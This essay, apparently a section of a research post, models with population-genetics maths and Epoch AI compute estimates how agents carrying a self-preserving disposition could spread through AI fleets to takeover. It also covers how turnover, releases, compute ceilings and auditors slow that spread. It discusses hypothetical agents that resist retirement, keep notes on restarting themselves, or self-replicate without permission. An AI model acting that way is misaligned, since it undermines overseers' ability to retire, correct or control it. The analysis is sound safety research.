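A small advantage s has to stay positive for a very long time for carriers to become common. At s = 1%, carriers that start at one in 10,000 need 926 periods to reach half the population, which is about two and a half years with daily turnover and 18 years with weekly turnover. The conditions that produce an advantage change much faster than that.

On 18 September 2026, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 models weren't deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 45 days later, and has sent their traffic to newer models since 1 December, according to Releasebot. A September estimate of their survival advantage would have been badly wrong by December.

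An update can just as easily undo an advantage stored in an agent's files. In September 2026, Google replaced its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, and changed the tools the agent uses to edit files on a customer's machine. It planned to shut down the old version 18 days later. If an agent's notes had explained how to restart itself with the old tools, those instructions could have stopped working that month.

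Suppose that turnover is daily and an auditor measures an advantage of 1.3%, just enough for carriers to become the majority in two years if it stays constant. Suppose also that a release or a new policy changes the advantage every two months. If each new value is equally likely to be positive or negative and is typically about as large as the first, carriers have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being the majority after two years. If the later advantages instead average half of the measured one, the chance is about 5% (own calculation, assuming normally distributed later advantages with a standard deviation equal to the first advantage).

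Some advantages could last longer because their causes persist. For example, people will probably stay reluctant to switch off systems that their work depends on, whatever model those systems use. But s could still change, because operators can make these systems easier to replace and a developer can start looking for the disposition.

With slow turnover, the advantage s would change before anyone could measure it. In the earlier example, an auditor needed around 20 periods to tell an s of 5% from sampling noise. If each period is a model release, that takes about three years (own calculation). With hourly turnover, it takes less than a day, and an advantage of 1% takes carriers from one in 10,000 to half the population in only 39 days. That is shorter than the usual gap between releases, so it is much safer to assume a constant s for agents that copy themselves every hour than for anything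 that spreads from one model to the next.

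## What does limited compute do to a takeover?

An agent that copied itself once an hour, and whose copies did the same, would become more than a billion agents in 30 hours if there were enough hardware for them all. Hardware sets a limit, the carrying capacity K, which is the largest number of AI instances that the available compute can run at once:

K = available compute / compute per instance

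While a population is well below K, carriers can multiply without displacing other agents. Once it reaches K, they can gain only the places that other agents lose. Most of the earlier calculations assumed a full fleet of fixed size, but the amount of hardware is growing quickly, and each agent can use only part of it.

### How many agents the world's chips can run

AI chips differ a lot in speed, so *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and real performance can be quite different.

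Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Probably 12 million were running if data centres take six months to install new chips, or 16 million if they take three. The total had tripled in a year. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

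The other half of the formula, compute per instance, depends heavily on how much text each agent is working with. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights and the stored results for everything the agent has read so far. Many agents can share one fetch of the weights, but each needs its own stored results, so agents with long inputs take up much more of a chip's time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI based the estimate on the time needed for calculations and for moving data, then lowered it by about a third to match 111 real test runs. The estimate requires that each user get at least 35 tokens per second, so dividing the total tokens per second by 35 gives the number of sessions that could run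 at once (own calculation).

| Input per request | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Sessions at once | Sessions per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the rest were equally efficient, K would have been between 36 million and 1.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, capacity for agents then grew 4.6-fold in a year. K for agents with the longest inputs may therefore now be about 160 million (own calculation). This estimate is probably too high, because older chips are much worse at this work.

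*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures the same thing more directly. The testers replay recorded sessions of coding agents, some of them 200 turns long, and add more simultaneous agents until the system becomes too slow. The trade publication Forkast reports that Nvidia's GB300 system ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, about 20 times as many as the older H200. These figures count only the power the chips use, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much. A million coding agents would therefore need about 22 megawatts on the newer chips and about 440 on the older ones (own calculation). For comparison, OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

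Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models, and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. It compared this output with the tokens needed for a day of human work and arrived at about 7 million "digital workers", with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. A digital worker is a quantity of work, not a running instance, but 19 trillion tokens a day is also enough for about 6 million sessions running continuously at 35 tokens per second (own calculation).

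So K is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But K doesn't appear in the odds formula, so a takeover takes as long with a million places as with a billion. Whether the places are full matters more than how many there are.

The available compute may already be fully used, or nearly so. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, which overlaps with its estimates of supply. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. The price of renting AI chips had also risen by about 30% that year, which is consistent with buyers competing for limited compute.

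### Two types under one ceiling

Suppose that a fleet starts small, and that operators copy each ordinary agent b times per period as long as they have plenty of hardware. As the hardware fills up, they have room for fewer copies. In the simplest version of this, which biologists call logistic growth, the copying rate falls in proportion to the share of places already taken. Write N for the number of ordinary agents and C for the number of carriers, and ignore retirement for the moment:

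growth of N = b × N × (1 − (N + C)/K)

growth of C = b(1 + c) × C × (1 − (N + C)/K)

The last bracket is close to 1 when the data centre is almost empty and reaches zero when every place is taken. So the total number of agents rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at K.

Both equations contain the same bracket, so it cancels when we compare them. At any moment, the number of carriers is growing 1 + c times as fast, in percentage terms, as the number of ordinary agents. If ordinary agents increase F-fold, carriers increase F^(1+c)-fold, and dividing the second by the first gives:

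odds after the expansion = odds before × F^c

With c = 20%, carriers multiply by 2^1.2, or 2.30, every time ordinary agents double, so the odds rise by 15% per doubling. A thousandfold expansion, or about ten doublings, raises the odds only fourfold.

| Expansion of ordinary agents (F) | c = 5% | c = 20% | c = 50% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.4 | 4.0 | 32 | 1,000 |
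| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 16 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table shows the factors by which the carriers' odds rise (own calculation). The copying rate b doesn't affect these factors. An expansion that takes a week raises the odds exactly as much as one that takes ten years, as long as there is room for the same number of doublings. If carriers start at one in 10,000 with c = 20%, ordinary agents would have to increase 10^20-fold before carriers matched them in number. Even from a fleet of 10,000, that would mean about 10^24 agents (own calculation).

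The rule also assumes that operators can copy a new agent immediately. Suppose they instead expand the fleet in ten rounds, and in each round make one copy of every ordinary agent and an average of 1.2 copies of every carrier. The odds then rise 2.6-fold instead of fourfold (own calculation), because operators can't copy the extra carriers from one round until the next.

### After the places are full

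In these equations, copying stops once the population reaches the ceiling, and the odds stay where the expansion left them. The odds change again only when operators retire agents and refill their places. If operators fill every place by copying, the log-odds rise by about d(a + c) per period, according to the earlier growth formula for a fixed number of places.

Limited compute usually makes a takeover much slower. If the fleet with c = 20% and no survival advantage expands a thousandfold within a few weeks, the number of carriers grows about 4,000-fold, but their share rises only from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,500. If operators then retire 5% of the fleet each week, the log-odds of the carriers' share rise by 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, a week. They must rise by about another 7.8 for carriers to reach half of the population, which takes about 15 years (own calculation).

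Turnover is therefore a better guide to how fast carriers would displace other agents in a full data centre than the rate at which they multiply in an empty one. If operators retired 5% of the fleet each day instead of each week, the same 15 years would shrink to just over two.

When a data centre is full, the amount of compute a carrier uses also matters. The analysis so far has assumed that every agent uses the same amount. If operators have a fixed compute budget, a carrier that uses 10% more compute than an ordinary agent leaves 1/1.1 times as many copies, which cancels a copying advantage of 10% (own calculation). A one-line self-preserving instruction in a character file adds almost no compute. A disposition that depends on a long record of past sessions could add a lot, since an agent with an input of 128,000 tokens needs about 12 times as much compute as one with 25,000.

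When a disposition is in the weights, the variant that carries it can't share weight fetches with the standard model, so each session takes much more chip time while the variant has few users. In Epoch AI's simplified model, before the corrections from test runs, one short session run alone uses as much time on a 72-chip rack as about 580 sessions in a large batch (own calculation). Operators can reduce this by using fewer chips, or by storing the variant as a small adapter on top of the standard weights. Still, a rare variant starts at a disadvantage that shrinks as it gains users, whereas agents that differ only in their files can share one set of weights from the start.

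### When the ceiling keeps rising

Real fleets already contain agents, and their size changes over time. If capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold a year, the number of places grows by about 3% a week. If capacity instead grows at the same rate as raw compute, 2.6-fold a year, the number of places grows by about 1.9% a week (own calculation).

Suppose that the number of places grows by a proportion g each period. Operators now have d + g places to fill for each agent in the fleet, d from retirements and g from new hardware. They fill a share f of all these places by copying, so a rare carrier becomes, on average,

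1 − d(1 − a) + f(d + g)(1 + c)

carriers. To gain share, carriers have to grow faster than the fleet, which multiplies by 1 + g. Subtracting 1 + g from this expression and dividing by d + g gives the condition for spreading:

a·d/(d + g) + f(1 + c) > 1

If the fleet isn't growing, g is zero and this condition reduces to the earlier one for a fixed number of places. Growth weakens only the survival advantage, because a carrier that avoids retirement keeps its old place but gets no claim on a new one. The table shows the share of the places that operators must fill by copying before carriers can spread, with d = 10% a week (own calculation).

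| Growth in places per week (g) | a = 90%, c = 0 | a = 10%, c = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 75% |
| 1.9% (2.6-fold a year) | 24% | 76% |
| 3% (4.6-fold a year) | 31% | 77% |
| 10% | 55% | 79% |
| 100% | 92% | 83% |

Carriers that rely on survival are set back much more than carriers that rely mostly on being copied. In the extreme case, agents that nobody ever retires or copies stay constant in number while the fleet grows around them. If the fleet grows 4.6-fold in a year, their share falls by 78%. A model whose loyal users prevent its retirement is in much the same position while the company adds data centres for its successor.

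Slow turnover makes the dilution worse. If operators retire only 2% of agents a week and the fleet grows by 3%, most of the places they fill are new. Carriers with a 90% survival advantage and no copying advantage then need f above 64% to increase their share, compared with 31% when turnover is 10% (own calculation).

But growth can also speed the spread of carriers that operators prefer to copy, provided that operators fill the new places with copies. If operators fill every place by copying, the carriers' log-odds rise by about d(a + c) + g·c per period. The first term comes from turnover. The second comes from growth and, over an F-fold expansion, multiplies the odds by F^c, the same factor as before.

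A company that opens a new data centre could well install its standard version there, even if it replaces retired agents by copying their neighbours. Suppose it fills every vacated place by copying and every new place with the standard version. Carriers then gain share only if a + c is greater than g/d. With a = 10%, c = 20% and d = 10%, the fleet can grow by at most 3% a week before carriers start losing share (own calculation), which is almost exactly how fast capacity for agents has grown recently. At that rate, the number of carriers would keep rising, but only as fast as the number of other agents.

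### Separate ceilings

In practice, companies divide up the world's compute, but the analysis so far treats it as one pool where a copy of any agent could end up anywhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, for both research and running their models. OpenAI used the most, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million), followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million and Anthropic with 1.2 million. OpenAI was therefore using about 11% to 15% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, and the five developers together were using 38% to 51% (own calculation).

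If a disposition exists only in the weights of one company's models, and nobody else can run those weights, it can't spread beyond that company's compute. Even if every OpenAI model had the disposition, carriers would occupy only about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's models on their own hardware, which Epoch AI thinks might raise the figure by around a quarter, but carriers would still occupy less than half.

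A limit on the compute that carriers can use is hard to detect while they are rare. Suppose carriers can run only in a pool with 1% of the world's compute, and start as one in 10,000 of all agents, or 1% of the agents in that pool. If their odds in the pool grow by 3% a week, they reach 10% of it after 81 weeks, and their share of all agents rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. An auditor with only the worldwide figures would estimate an advantage of 2.9% a week and predict takeover after another 243 weeks, but the carriers will fill their pool and stop at 1% of all agents (own calculation). The auditor could not reliably detect this limit from the log-odds line until carriers were already common in the pool, so they would need to know where carriers are able to run.

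The boundaries between pools of compute are mostly commercial, and they change. Epoch AI found that five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of it is for rent. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using a few months earlier. That contract raised the limit on how far any disposition in Anthropic's models could spread, whether or not the disposition had contributed to Anthropic's success.

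Such changes could be large. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A disposition shared by both companies' models could then spread to more than half of the AI population without having any advantage over other dispositions within either company's fleet.

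Agents that operate without anybody's permission would also be limited by the hardware they could reach and keep. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small AI models might soon be able to replicate without human help, though probably slowly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Such copies might not have to compete with company-run agents for places. But if they could reach only 1% of the world's compute, their share of it would stay at about 1% however well they multiplied. That could still be a lot of agents, since 1% of a K of 160 million is 1.6 million.

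### One fleet from start to finish

Our example fleet has a million places, all full, and 100 of its agents are carriers. Operators retire 10% of ordinary agents each week (d). They are 10% less likely to retire carriers (a) and copy them 20% more often (c). Copying is perfect, the standard version is never a carrier, and for now the fleet doesn't grow and nobody screens it.

Suppose operators fill half of the empty places by copying (f = 50%). In the first week they retire nine carriers and about 100,000 ordinary agents. They make 50,000 copies, six of them from carriers, so 97 carriers are left. The number keeps falling by 3% a week. About 20 are left after a year, and the average number drops below one shortly before the end of the third year (own calculation).

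If operators fill every place by copying (f = 100%), they make 12 copies of carriers in the first week instead of six, which leaves 103 carriers. The number of carriers then grows by about 3% a week, reaching about 465 after one year and 10,000, or 1% of the fleet, after three. Carriers make up about 17% of the fleet after five years and more than half after 315 weeks, or about six years (own calculation).

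We can see which inputs matter most by halving or doubling each one while keeping the others fixed. The table gives the resulting years to takeover for the fleet that otherwise takes six years (own calculation).

| Input | Starting value | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied share (f) | 100% | Carriers die out | Not possible |
| Turnover rate (d) | 10% a week | 12 years | 3.1 years |
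| Copying advantage (c) | 20% | 9.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Survival advantage (a) | 10% | 7.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Carriers at the start | 100 | 6.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Places, with the same share of carriers | 1 million | 6 years | 6 years |

The copied share (f) comes first because it is the only input in the table that changes the outcome when halved. Much smaller reductions also matter: takeover takes 7.8 years at f = 95% and 11 years at f = 90%, and at f = 85% carriers level off below half. Copying fidelity (h) has the same effect, because only the product f·h matters. Takeover also takes 11 years in a fleet that copies every agent but loses the trait in one copy out of ten.

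Turnover comes next in the table, but it matters more than its position suggests because we know so little about it. Operators might replace a tenth of their agents in a day in one system and in three months in another. With the same advantages, takeover would take about ten months in the first system and 79 years in the second.

The copying advantage has more effect than the survival advantage here only because it starts out twice as large. Early on, the growth rate depends on their sum, so raising either by five percentage points would help carriers equally.

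The number of carriers at the start has little effect, even across a wide range. A fleet that starts with 10,000 carriers instead of 100 reaches takeover in about three years, and a fleet that starts with one takes about nine if that carrier's line survives. The size of the fleet matters only because it affects whether the line survives. With these inputs, a single carrier's line has about a one in four chance of surviving (own calculation).

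More hardware speeds up a takeover only slightly. If the fleet grows by 3% a week and operators also fill all of the new places by copying, takeover comes after 5.2 years instead of six, even though the fleet has by then grown about 3,000-fold, to three billion agents (own calculation).

New releases can matter much more. A release every 26 weeks would stop the spread if each one cut the carriers' odds by 54%. If each cut the odds by only 30%, takeover would take about 11 years instead of six.

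That is about the same delay as lowering the copied share to 90%, but the two together prevent a takeover. Growth is slower at f = 90% and slows further as carriers become common, until each 30% cut removes as much as the carriers regain before the next release. Carriers then hover around a quarter of the fleet (own calculation).
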